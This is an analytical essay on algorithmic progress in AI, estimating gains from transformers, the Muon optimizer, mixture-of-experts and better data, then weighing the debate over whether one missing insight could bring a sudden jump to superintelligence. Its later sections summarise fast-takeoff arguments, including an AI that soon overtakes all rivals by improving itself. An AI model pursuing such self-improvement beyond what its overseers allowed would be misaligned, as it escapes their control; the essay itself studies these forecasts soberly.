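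To isolate the transformer, they let its loss differ from that of other designs by a fixed percentage. Their data had 103 transformers and 127 other models, mostly recurrent. At the same size, amount of text and date, the transformers' loss was 4.6% lower, which they converted into a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. At threefold progress a year, that equals

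ln 7.2 / ln 3 = 1.97 / 1.10 ≈ 1.8 years

of progress, or between 1.1 and 3.5 years across the interval. Ho and colleagues likewise put it at nearly two years.

The estimate depends on published results, where methods and budgets improved together and their effects are hard to separate. It also counts only arithmetic operations, so it leaves out the benefit of parallel training. An LSTM with the same number of operations would have taken far longer to train on the same chips. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer may also have helped developers use more computation. When they compared an LSTM from 2016 with a transformer from 2018, they attributed 79% of the improvement to the larger model and 21% to better methods.

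Their model also assumes that the transformer's gain is the same at every compute budget, but a later study suggests that the gain varies with the budget.

### A gain that grows with the budget

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, ran experiments instead of relying on published results. They trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, all below 30 million weights, on the same web text, and recorded the lowest loss each design reached for a given amount of computation. With C operations, the loss above the floor was about

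- LSTM: 39.7 · C^(−0.067)
- modern transformer: 86.2 · C^(−0.093)

The transformer starts from a larger multiplier, but its loss falls faster as computation increases. To match a transformer that used C operations, an LSTM needs a number of operations that grows like C^(0.093/0.067), or C^1.39. The ratio between the two, called the compute-equivalent gain, is therefore scale-dependent. It grows like C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in the transformer's computation multiplies it by about 2.4.

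The two formulas resemble those of an old algorithm and a new one that has a better exponent but a worse constant factor. If the curves are extended to smaller amounts of compute, they cross at around 10¹³ operations, below which the LSTM would be the better choice. An H100 chip does that many operations in about a hundredth of a second. Unlike the fast matrix algorithms, the transformer therefore had a crossover size far below anything people wanted to run.

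The table shows the gain at four budgets. The last two rows are extrapolations to the typical budgets of notable models in those years. The figure of 352 is much lower than the formula for the modern transformer would give, because it is for an early transformer that lacked later refinements and had a less efficient balance between weights and training text.

| Training computation | Gain over the LSTM | Years of progress at threefold a year |
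|---|---|---|
| About 10¹⁵ operations | 7.9 | 1.9 |
| About 3 × 10¹⁶ operations | 29 | 3.1 |
| Budgets of 2017 | 77 | 4.0 |
| Budgets of 2023 (1.3 × 10²² operations) | 352 | 5.3 |

The 7.9-fold gain in the first row includes every improvement Gundlach and colleagues tested, not just the transformer. They also measured the later refinements one at a time. For example, a newer way of encoding word order gave a 1.44-fold gain, and changing where the network rescales its numbers gave 1.87-fold. All the separate gains, including the switch from LSTMs, multiply to 21.7-fold, nearly three times what the changes achieved together. Forecasts that multiply gains from separate papers will therefore probably overestimate progress.

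For 2012 to 2023, they could account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold at 2023 budgets. Because gains multiply, each one's share is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. The transformer's 352-fold gain therefore has a share of ln 352 / ln 3,360, or 72%.

Another 3.7-fold gain came from changing the balance between model size and training text, which required no new algorithm. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of a larger budget on a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the amount of text should grow as fast as the model. With a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, the older rule gives a model with 50 billion weights and 43 billion training tokens, while the newer one gives about 6 billion weights and 370 billion tokens. This gain also depends on scale, because the two rules roughly agree at the budgets Kaplan's group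 tested and diverge at larger ones.

### How firm the 352 is

The experiments stopped several orders of magnitude below the compute budgets of 2023, and Epoch AI describes the extrapolation as heroic. The result is sensitive to the difference between the two exponents. With the loss at 10¹⁶ operations held fixed, making that difference 25% smaller reduces the total gain from 3,360 to 485, and making it 25% larger raises the gain to 35,860.

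The experiments may overstate the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers and much less time on LSTMs. A better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The experiments may also understate the advantage, because they used passages of only 128 tokens and attention is most useful over longer distances.

The conversion into years is even less certain, because it depends on what counts as normal progress. The threefold yearly rate already includes the transformer's contribution. Without it, the total gain over eleven years falls from 3,360-fold to 9.5-fold, or about 1.23-fold a year. At that rate, a 352-fold gain equals 28 years of progress. That figure is too high, because the total leaves out gains from better data. Epoch AI's best guess for all progress in methods and data is tenfold a year, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold.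 At tenfold a year, the 352-fold gain equals two and a half years of progress.

### Why a large gain can arrive without a visible jump

Even if the 28-year figure were right, nobody experienced the gain as a jump, because it didn't arrive all at once. By extrapolation, it was already 77-fold at 2017 budgets, and it grew another 4.6-fold over the next six years as developers spent more. That growth of about 1.3-fold a year came from an algorithm that already existed, but to someone comparing each year's models with an old LSTM, it would have looked like a steady series of new discoveries.

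Gundlach and colleagues show that measured efficiency gains can depend heavily on the baseline. In a series of transformers that use the same methods every year and differ only in their growing compute budgets, efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to a simpler transformer.

A developer whose compute budget stays small also misses most of the progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* quotes an earlier version of the study, which had larger totals. In that version, methods improved 21,400-fold by 2025 for developers whose budgets grew with the field, but only 155-fold for those who stayed at 10¹⁸ operations.

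The size of the jump therefore depends on when someone finds the method. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, its first large training run might have brought the whole 352-fold gain in one step. Forethought points out that such a late discovery is unlikely. With a gain that large, even a badly built transformer would easily beat the best LSTM, so somebody would probably have noticed it earlier. Growing budgets make scale-dependent methods easier to find, so these methods tend to be discovered earlier and the jump tends to stay small.

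This protection is weaker for a method that is worse than its rivals at every size researchers can afford to test. Only a developer with a very large budget could discover its value, and might do so suddenly. Small tests can also overstate a method's value. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale.

The historical record doesn't clearly show whether progress sped up abruptly in 2017. Ho and colleagues estimated the rate of progress before and after each of several dates. Progress was much faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the difference nearly vanished when they split the data at another year between 2016 and 2020. They saw no strong evidence of a drastic speedup.

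### AlexNet

AlexNet looks more like a jump, because an annual contest recorded it. Starting in 2010, teams in the ImageNet competition wrote programs to label photographs. The best program mislabeled 28.2% of them in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 AlexNet, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, mislabeled 16.4%.

At the earlier pace of 2.4 percentage points a year, the 9.4-point improvement would have taken almost four years. It took one, so AlexNet was about three years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives this estimate, along with a lead of four years if the error rate normally falls by a constant percentage and six if its reciprocal rises steadily. All three estimates are below the ten-year threshold, but the earlier trend is a very weak baseline because it consists of only two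 contests.

AlexNet used an existing design, the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image. Researchers had trained such networks to read handwritten digits in the 1980s. The Toronto team made some improvements to the training method and trained AlexNet on over a million labeled photographs, using two graphics chips made for video games. The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection led by Fei-Fei Li, who recalled that "pre-ImageNet, people did not believe in data." Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that many of her colleagues doubted that the algorithms of the day would benefit from so many images.

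Anyone watching only for better algorithms would therefore have missed most of what made AlexNet work, but methods also mattered. Ho and colleagues describe how Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a 1989 digit-reading network and trained it with modern techniques, which cut its error rate by 60% without making it larger.

### The Muon optimizer

An optimizer computes how to change a model's weights after each batch of training text. It starts from the gradient, which lists how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. AdamW, for years the standard optimizer for language models, scales the change for each weight separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats the changes to a table of weights as one matrix.

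Any such matrix is a sum of simple patterns of different strengths, and in practice a few strong patterns dominate. Muon makes the strengths roughly equal, so that the weak patterns also affect the weights. It does this by matrix multiplication, repeating a step that turns a strength s into

3.4445·s − 4.7750·s³ + 2.0315·s⁵

A pattern with strength 0.1 rises to 0.34, then to 0.99, and then stays between about 0.7 and 1.2. A pattern that starts at 1 stays in the same range. Five rounds are usually enough.

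Published estimates of the Muon optimizer's gain over AdamW range from about 1.1-fold to twofold. *Muon* (2025) tested it on several sizes of language model and found that it needed 48 to 52% as many operations as AdamW, and that the saving grew slightly with model size. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that studies like this were comparing new optimizers with a badly tuned AdamW. They made AdamW up to twice as fast in one widely used setup by changing a single setting. After tuning AdamW and ten rivals with equal care, they found that the advantage of Muon and similar methods was 1.4-fold for models with 0.1 billion weights and only 1.1-fold at 1.2 billion. At threefold progress a year, a twofold gain equals about eight months of progress, and a 1.1-fold gain about one month.

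Results from 2026 suggest that the advantage doesn't disappear in larger models, though it depends on what one counts:

- *Loss for a given amount of computation.* *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* (2026) measured a 1.55-fold gain for Muon and 2.01-fold for a variant that controls the length and direction of each list of weights separately. *Puro-2B* (2026) found that another variant added 1.19-fold to Muon's own gain.
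- *Time on the clock.* *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) tested image-generating models with 1.3 to 15 billion weights. Muon reached a lower loss per training step at every size, but each step took longer, so AdamW got to intermediate losses sooner. In the small models of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the training time, which left AdamW ahead on language and Muon ahead on images.

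The time penalty depends on how the code is written, and Wen and colleagues cite work that reduced the extra computation to under 10%. Several leading developers evidently consider the gain worthwhile. According to *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* (2026), the Chinese models Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 were all trained with Muon.

Muon would be far more important if its gain grew with scale, as the transformer's did. Ramani and Jain (2026), in *On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws*, found such an effect in a simplified mathematical model of learning. Loss fell with model size with an exponent of 0.31 under a Muon-like method and 0.16 under an AdamW-like one. Real language models have so far shown no such difference. The exponents in *Improving Neural Network Training by Decoupling the Magnitude and Direction* were nearly identical for all three optimizers, and Gundlach and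 colleagues found little difference between AdamW and a much older method. A better optimizer therefore seems to give a one-time, constant-factor gain.

### Mixture-of-experts and cheaper attention

A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. If a layer has 64 experts and uses 4 for each token, it can store 16 times as many expert parameters as it uses for any one token.

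Gundlach and colleagues assumed a fixed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts, based on earlier comparisons. Forethought cites two studies with much higher estimates, sevenfold at 10²² operations and 20-fold at 10²⁰. Both studies find that the gain grows with the compute budget, yet the larger estimate is for the smaller budget, so they disagree. Even a sevenfold gain would match Ho and colleagues' estimate for the transformer. Researchers proposed the basic idea in 1991 and Google applied it to large language models in 2017, but most leading open models adopted it only in the mid-2020s. If the gain was as large as the transformer's, it spread so slowly that hardly anyone called it a breakthrough.

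Making attention more efficient saves a much larger share of a model's computation on long texts than on short ones. Attention compares every token with all the earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length, while the rest of the model's computation grows in proportion to the length. In a standard transformer that represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers, attention takes about 8% of the arithmetic for a text of 4,096 tokens and 57% for one of 65,536. In 2025 DeepSeek published a method that compares each token with only a selection of the earlier ones, and reported that it ran attention up to nine times as fast at the longer length. By Amdahl's law, a ninefold speedup in attention would make the whole model run about twice as fast on the long text and 1.07 times as fast on the short one. The benefit is mostly that models can take on tasks with long inputs,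 such as working on a large codebase.

### Better data

Some of what looks like progress in methods comes from better training text. Epoch AI points out that if efficiency improved tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, even though the two designs aren't that different.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment from September 2026, measured the gains from better data and better model recipes separately. It combined seven recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public text collections from the same years, in training runs of up to 10¹⁹ operations. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so it scored the models on ten fairly easy tests of ability. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. All the recipes were transformers, so the comparison leaves out the switch from LSTMs.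 It also used small models, which benefit more from careful filtering because they have less room for useless text.

The same article argues that compute-equivalent gains undervalue work on model design. Many design changes kept large training runs from failing or made them fit into memory. Such a change may be necessary for a large run even if it saves no compute on a small one.

A gain in efficiency may also depend on a better model already existing. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, a small model that learned from the outputs of Google's BERT, kept 97% of BERT's ability with about 3% of the training computation. This reduction of more than 30-fold leaves out the computation used to train BERT, and copying BERT couldn't produce a better model.

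### Whether smooth loss hides sudden abilities

Nobody uses a model for its loss, and abilities can change abruptly while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a task has a certain number of steps and the model has to get all of them right. The table shows how often it succeeds as its error rate per step keeps halving:

| Errors per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 0.001% |
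| 10% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 78% | 28% |
| 1.25% | 88% | 53% |

On the 50-step task, the first halving brings almost no visible progress, and then the success rate climbs quickly.

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected dozens of tasks on which language models had scored near chance until they reached a certain size and then improved sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that most of these jumps came from the scoring. In one large collection of tests, over 92% of the cases they examined involved two scoring rules that gave no partial credit. When they gave GPT-3 credit for each correct digit in arithmetic problems, its progress became smooth. This makes such jumps easier to predict, but they are still real, because a sum with most of the digits right is no use to someone who needs the correct answer.

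Some changes inside a model are abrupt. Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2022 that small transformers learn to continue repeated patterns during a short period early in training. For example, if "Ms. Okafor" appeared earlier in a text, the model learns to predict "Okafor" after the next "Ms." The model's ability to use earlier parts of the text rises sharply over the same period, but the loss curve has only a small bump.

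For a new method to cause a capability jump in this way, many tasks would have to cross their thresholds together. A method with a sevenfold gain advances all tasks at once, as does a sevenfold increase in training computation. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training computation of notable models grows 4.1-fold a year, which amounts to a sevenfold increase every 17 months. If abilities depend only on loss, the new method produces early the abilities that developers would otherwise have reached over the next 17 months. Some of these will seem to appear suddenly, as some do in any 17-month period.

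A model's abilities don't depend only on its loss. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that LSTMs predicted the first tokens of a passage about as well as transformers did, but stopped improving after fewer than a hundred tokens, while transformers kept improving as the passage went on. An LSTM with enough extra computation could match a transformer's average loss and still be much worse at following instructions from several pages earlier. For tasks like that, even 352 times as much computation might not have made up for the lack of attention.

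## Whether AI is likely to hinge on one missing insight

The transformer has come closest so far to being a single method that improved AI's abilities broadly, and even it didn't bring a clear jump. But the most important method may still be undiscovered. Some researchers believe that intelligence rests on one fairly simple learning algorithm, and that AI will go from unimpressive to far beyond human ability soon after someone discovers it. Others expect progress to keep coming from many small improvements.

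### The case for a missing insight

The dispute goes back to 2008, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the dangers of AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky described an insight as abstract knowledge that lets people tackle a huge set of problems at once, as calculus did. He thought a small team with the last few insights needed could build an AI that soon overtook everyone else's, especially once it began to improve itself.

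He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite. As long as each splitting atom set off less than one further split on average, any reaction died out. The team built the pile up steadily, layer by layer, but its behavior changed completely once that average passed one. At 1.0006, the reaction doubled every two minutes.

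In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked how much extra ability a mind gains from a given amount of improvement. His main evidence was human evolution. Human brains are three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and evolution produced the difference in a few million years of blind trial and error. He concluded that intelligence doesn't become steadily harder to add as it approaches the human level.

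The philosopher Nick Bostrom put a similar idea into a formula in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Recalcitrance is how hard a system is to improve. If researchers lack one key insight, recalcitrance is very high until somebody finds it and may be very low afterwards. Bostrom wrote that AI could then go from below human level to far above it without stopping in between.

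*Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) gives a detailed recent version of the argument. Byrnes thinks there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that their developers compensate with enormous amounts of computation and engineering. His evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units of similar structure. He regards it as more or less one learning algorithm that starts out knowing nothing. People used the same brain design to learn farming, physics and rocketry, none of which existed when it evolved. There are dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program that can do the same things.

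Once a program based on this core does anything impressive, Byrnes expects it to need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that learns and solves problems much better than people in essentially every field. He thinks this step would take two years at most, and doesn't rule out a single training run that passes both points. AI 2027 describes a scenario with millions of person-years of research between them. Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes gives self-improvement a minor role, because he thinks an AI that is already excellent at AI research would be excellent at everything else too, so the decisive change would have happened by then.

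### What has to be true for a jump

This argument holds only if the core is simple enough for a small group to find, partial versions of it are of little use, and computers that can run it already exist.

The evidence that intelligence has a simple core comes mostly from the human genome. *Secret sauce for intelligence*, a wiki page that maps the dispute, gives the genome's information content as about 750 megabytes. Only part of that concerns the brain, so the instructions for building a human learner must be shorter. But a short algorithm can be very hard to find, since there are 2^8,000,000 possible files of even one megabyte. Some commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* also doubt that the genome holds the whole algorithm, because the cells that read it supply some of the machinery.

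The core could also be simple and already known. The main components of a transformer and its training method can be described in a few pages, and most of the complexity is in what the model learns. AI Impacts points out that if people already have the algorithm and lack only the hardware to run it at a large enough scale, progress would normally be continuous. One commenter on Byrnes's post thinks that the cortex and the transformer do roughly the same thing, and that other parts of the brain do what language models can't. In that case the next advance would be an addition to language models and could build on what developers have learned about them.

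Several newer designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM, match the transformer without clearly beating it. One commenter took this as a sign that most gains come from scale, whatever the design. Another replied that all these designs might share a limitation that a different approach would avoid. Nobody has built such an approach, so the evidence fits both views.

The premise about partial versions is the most important one for a jump. Bostrom illustrated how it could hold with a system that has a specialized part and a general part, and always uses whichever gives the better answer. The specialized part scores 50 every year. The general part scores 1 in the first year and doubles annually. By the sixth year the general part has improved 32-fold, but the system's score is still 50. Anyone watching only the system's score would have no warning before it rises to 64 in the seventh year, then to 128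 and 256 in the next two.

Even in this example, the score starts to climb quickly when the general part takes over, but it doesn't jump, because the two parts are about equally good at that point. A jump would require the general part to improve very fast or to stay untested until it was much better than the other part.

Byrnes thinks language models make a sudden jump more likely, because they can already do so much that a new method will attract little attention until it does something they can't. He compares the new method to AlphaZero, which started from scratch and needed most of its development to reach the level of a skilled human, but little more to go far beyond it. He argues that language models got useful abilities early by imitating human text, which a brain-like learner wouldn't do.

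Humans are evidence against the idea that AI hinges on one missing insight. AI Impacts notes that if a perfect general intelligence would be much smarter than a human, then humans show that less perfect versions can work. Chimpanzees are arguably a still simpler version that works. New technologies also usually work badly before they work well, as reasoning models did. However, a bad early version doesn't guarantee a gradual transition. Early cars were worse than horses and drew little investment, so they had a lot of room to improve quickly once people took them seriously.

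The premise that the hardware exists seems much more likely to be true. Byrnes guesses that training human-level AI would take about one gaming graphics card and a thousandth of the computation used to train language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, so a thousandth is 2.5 × 10²¹. A commenter roughly estimates that the brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime, which is 120 times as many. Even if training took that many, it would have cost about $200,000 in 2025, which any serious laboratory could afford.

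His guess also implies a jump by the definition used for other technologies. The largest training runs of 2025 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A method that only matched those models with 2.5 × 10²¹ operations would have a compute-equivalent gain of 200,000. At threefold progress a year, that equals

ln 200,000 / ln 3 = 12.2 / 1.10 ≈ 11 years

of progress, just enough for a moderate discontinuity. At tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess for all progress in methods and data, it equals about five years.

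Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, draws the opposite conclusion from cheap hardware. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that a new method would first work in an inefficient form on a huge cluster of chips. He expects somebody to use such a cluster to train a system that automates large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Byrnes thinks developers would remove most of the inefficiency earlier, while the method still looked irrelevant. Who is right depends on whether extra computation can make up for missing pieces of the algorithm. It did for the early transformer, but it might not help a method that hardly works until all its pieces are in place.

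### Many small innovations

Hanson agreed that a small team could pull far ahead if one or two unexpected insights were enough to create a very capable general AI. He said the main dispute was over "the lumpiness and number of key insights" required. He expected that many would be needed, and argued that studies of innovation in the economy find that most gains come from small steps that slowly improve each field.

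He also questioned whether intelligence is one thing that somebody could invent. A company can specialize in making cars, but nobody specializes in making cities, because a city combines thousands of separate technologies. If intelligence is more like a city, the last missing piece won't add much more than the ones before it.

In 2016 Hanson suggested testing this by collecting data on many software projects and seeing whether some group of AI programs gains more from single innovations than other software does. Researchers could also check whether citations are more concentrated on a few papers in AI than in other fields. Citations are a weak measure, though, because a paper can receive thousands for supplying a useful dataset. Hanson conceded that neither side could easily prove the other wrong.

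AI Impacts responds to the one-algorithm claim by noting that people have invented many simple things, yet large discontinuities have been rare. Even if simple inventions cause jumps more often than complicated ones, any particular one is unlikely to cause a jump. It would take a strong reason to believe that intelligence is an exception, simple and valuable in a way that no earlier invention has been. AI Impacts would find the argument compelling if it turned out both that intelligence is unusually simple even among inventions and that very simple inventions tend to cause jumps that its researchers had failed to notice.

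Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, objected that whether an algorithm could do human-level reasoning with little compute is a fact about computation, so ships and bridges would have developed in the same way whether or not one exists. This is a good objection to using the history of ships to estimate whether the algorithm exists. But a jump also requires that nobody finds the algorithm, or any useful part of it, until late, and the history of other inventions is some evidence about that.

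The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argues that when a problem matters, people work on it and usually find a fairly good algorithm quickly, after which progress is slow. He said he knew of very few cases in which one paper cut the computation needed to solve a problem by many orders of magnitude after people had started to care about it, and that nearly all breakthroughs that large had come earlier.

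Sorting has a much faster algorithm than the simple methods, but its discovery did not cause a sudden jump in what computers could do. Simple methods take about n² steps to put n items in order, while merge sort, which repeatedly combines short sorted lists into longer ones, takes about n · log₂ n. For a million items, merge sort needs about 50,000 times fewer steps, the same gain as the fast Fourier transform. But John von Neumann wrote down a merge sort in 1945, when hardly any electronic computers existed, and the US census had used another fast sorting method with punched cards in 1890, so nobody spent decades sorting millions of records on a computer by a slow method before switching to a fast one.

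The fast Fourier transform is an exception to Christiano's rule, because in 1965 scientists already had long records to analyze and most were using much slower methods. Christiano expects a few exceptions. His rough guess is that big jumps account for about 10% of progress on problems people care about, measured on a logarithmic scale. If a field improves a millionfold, big jumps would then contribute a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4, and smaller improvements would contribute the remaining factor of about 250,000.

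Two cases from earlier exceed this share. Integer-programming software improved about 29,000-fold between 1991 and 2007, and one release in 1998 accounted for more than a factor of ten. Its share was therefore at least

ln 10 / ln 29,000 = 2.30 / 10.3 ≈ 22%

The transformer accounted for an estimated 72% of progress in language models, although most of that gain appeared gradually as budgets grew. These are well-known breakthroughs, so they don't show that 10% is too low on average, only that the average is a poor guide to how much a field's most important method contributes.

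### How often technologies have jumped

The largest study of sudden progress is the AI Impacts investigation, which covered 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology, including ships, bridges and explosives. The researchers first looked for inventions that seemed likely to have caused jumps, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from others. They then chose measures for which they could find historical data and checked each new record for a discontinuity.

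| Type of discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10 years of progress | 88 | 20 of 38 |
| At least 100 years | 39 | 15 of 38 |
| At least 10 years, with a clear earlier trend | 20 | 16 of 38 |
| At least 100 years, with a clear earlier trend | 14 | 12 of 38 |

Ten separate events caused the 14 discontinuities in the last row, and nearly a third of the trends had at least one very large and convincing jump. The researchers describe their figures as a loose upper bound for similar technologies because they picked trends that seemed likely to contain such jumps. However, they studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps.

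The same data can give very different probabilities for AI. On average, each trend had 0.001 large, robust discontinuities a year, which implies about a 1% chance in a decade. But 1.4% of new data points were such discontinuities. If AI systems set a new record every month for ten years, a 1.4% chance each time would make at least one such jump about 82% likely. Neither estimate is very reliable. Some of the trends include thousands of years with little progress and poor data, which lowers the yearly rate. Monthly records are also much closer together than most of the historical ones, so each is less likely to be a large jump. The study supports the view that jumps are unusual, but its data can't be used to calculate a precise probability for AI.

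On average, large robust discontinuities accounted for 16% of a trend's logarithmic progress. This is close to Christiano's 10%, and the choice of trends probably raised the 16% figure.

One of the ten events, the discovery of ceramic superconductors, resembles the discovery Byrnes expects. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. For decades researchers had worked mainly with metals, and the record for that temperature rose by about 0.41 degrees Celsius a year. In 1986 two IBM researchers found superconductivity in a ceramic at about 35 degrees above absolute zero, 26 years ahead of the trend. In 1987 a related ceramic worked at 93 degrees above absolute zero. That 58-degree rise would have taken about 140 years at the old pace.

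Ceramic superconductors worked at higher temperatures than metal ones from the first result, and a small change in composition then brought a much larger jump. The field was already well studied and had obvious commercial value. But the jump was in only one property. The ceramics are brittle and hard to make into wire, so most hospital scanners still use metal superconductors, which must be kept far colder. A new learning algorithm could likewise be much better in one respect, such as learning from few examples, and still take years to become useful.

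### Why proofs jump and performance climbs

Two surveys of algorithms seem to disagree about whether progress is gradual. Grace (2013) looked at measured performance in six areas: SAT solving, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. Improvements there were mostly small and formed a fairly smooth curve, and better algorithms contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Sherry and Thompson's history of algorithm families instead shows large, infrequent steps, and 14% of the families had improvements that transformed how people could use them.

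The two findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Sherry and Thompson tracked worst-case running times, which stay flat until somebody finds an algorithm with a better guarantee. Grace tracked how well programs did on actual problems. That also depends on tuning, better code, shortcuts for typical inputs and the time people take to adopt a new method, all of which spread the gains out.

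Factoring shows how a large step in theory can leave a smooth record in practice. The task is to find the prime numbers whose product is a given number. These are some of the records for numbers with no special form that makes them easier:

| Year | Digits | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 100 | quadratic sieve |
| 1994 | 129 | quadratic sieve |
| 1996 | 130 | number field sieve |
| 1999 | 155 | number field sieve |
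| 2009 | 232 | number field sieve |

The number field sieve was a major theoretical advance because its running time grows much more slowly with the number of digits than the previous method's. Yet its first record in this table was only one digit longer than the one before. The standard formulas for the two methods' running times, without constant factors, give about the same time at 130 digits and make the newer method about 120 times as fast at 232 digits. People switched near the crossover size, and the advantage grew as they factored longer numbers.

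Suppose instead that nobody had discovered the number field sieve until 2009. The same formulas suggest that the older method could have factored a number of about 200 digits with the computation that factored one of 232 digits. The discovery would then have added about 32 digits at once, or about five years of progress at the average rate of about six digits a year between 1988 and 2009.

As with the transformer, the size of the jump from a missing insight in AI would depend on how late researchers found it. Byrnes in effect claims that AI is already far above the crossover size of an undiscovered algorithm, the scale at which it would start to outperform current methods. The history of algorithms doesn't rule this out, but few important ones have stayed undiscovered so long after passing that point.

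### Whether old problems are a guide to AI

Factoring, chess and linear programming are well-defined problems with decades of measurements, which makes them easy to study but may also make progress on them unusually smooth. Christiano accepts that board games are selected for having an obvious simple approach, so progress on them starts early. Chess has also kept a single measure of success, while image recognition researchers kept moving to harder tasks. He thinks this mostly makes the chess data cleaner and only slightly changes how progress happens.

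A single insight may matter more in a new field, where the first good ideas can improve results greatly, as alpha-beta pruning did for early chess programs. But AI as a whole dates from the 1950s, and companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it, so people have a strong incentive to look for better methods. The search for an algorithm based on the brain is a much smaller field, and an advance there could be large compared with the field's earlier progress. To cause a jump in AI capability, though, the advance would have to make brain-based methods more capable than language models, which are also improving quickly.

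Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that AI could easily hinge on one missing insight. He thought the decisive system might come from a line of work that hardly anyone had pursued since a prototype two years earlier. Christiano answered that the more valuable an approach looks, the more people work on it, so big opportunities rarely stay open for long. This reply is much weaker for an approach that looks worthless until it is nearly finished than for one that already shows some promise.

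Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier are rare in technologies with huge profit potential. His examples of exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, whose thickest part is closer to the hands. These show that people can overlook simple ideas, but nobody had spent billions of dollars looking for them. Nuclear chain reactions are a closer match, though Byrnes calls that example arguable.

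He also asked why nobody had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers from 1859, despite a million-dollar prize. He suggested that it might just be hard, and that the missing learning algorithm might be hard in the same way. AI proved the hypothesis in November 2026. The 167-year wait supports his point that capable people can search for a long time without finding an answer that exists. But an incomplete proof proves nothing, and the comparison assumes that a partial version of the learning algorithm would likewise learn nothing. Byrnes needs to show this, because incomplete learning algorithms often do learn something.

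### Probabilities and recent evidence

Greenblatt gave some of the most specific estimates in a 2025 comment on Byrnes's post. He called them his rough current view and said he might change them a lot after more thought.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips takes a system from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before better-resourced groups build powerful AI | about 3% |
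| A new method suddenly brings at least two years' worth of overall AI progress, before AI can do all AI research | about 10% |
| The same, at any time before extremely advanced superintelligence | about 20% |
| Language models turn out to be the main route to human-level general AI, if it arrives before 2035 | about 65% |

The 3% also assumes that other groups aren't deliberately holding back. Greenblatt equates two years of overall progress with a 400-fold increase in effective compute, or 20-fold a year, because he counts larger budgets as well as better methods. A new algorithm that provided the whole gain would equal about five and a half years of progress in methods at threefold a year. That is about half of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a moderate discontinuity, so a jump that large would have to be less likely than his 10%.

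Another forum comment gives about a 10% chance that a big algorithmic breakthrough takes AI from well below very powerful to very powerful within about a month. It gives about a 40% chance that very powerful AI arrives after a change of method within the previous year has sped up progress substantially for a while. Together, the estimates put the chance that a recent change of method is involved at about 50%. The comment is probably Greenblatt's too, since it makes his argument about bad early versions in nearly the same words.

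Greenblatt also thinks the evidence so far favors the gradual view by about two to one. People who expected gradual progress predicted huge investment in AI before it became extremely powerful, and that investment has happened, whereas people who expected a sudden breakthrough didn't predict it. After this update, someone who had thought the two views equally likely would give the sudden one 33%, and someone who had given it 90% would give it 82%.

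Some people who follow language models closely still think the models lack something basic. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* notes that developers pay experts to write many worked examples and practice tasks, much as an earlier generation paid experts to turn their knowledge into rules. It argues that if models need so much help, they lack "the critical core of learning". On this view, robots are the clearest case. A person can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little practice, so the hardware is already good enough for useful work and the missing part must be the algorithm.

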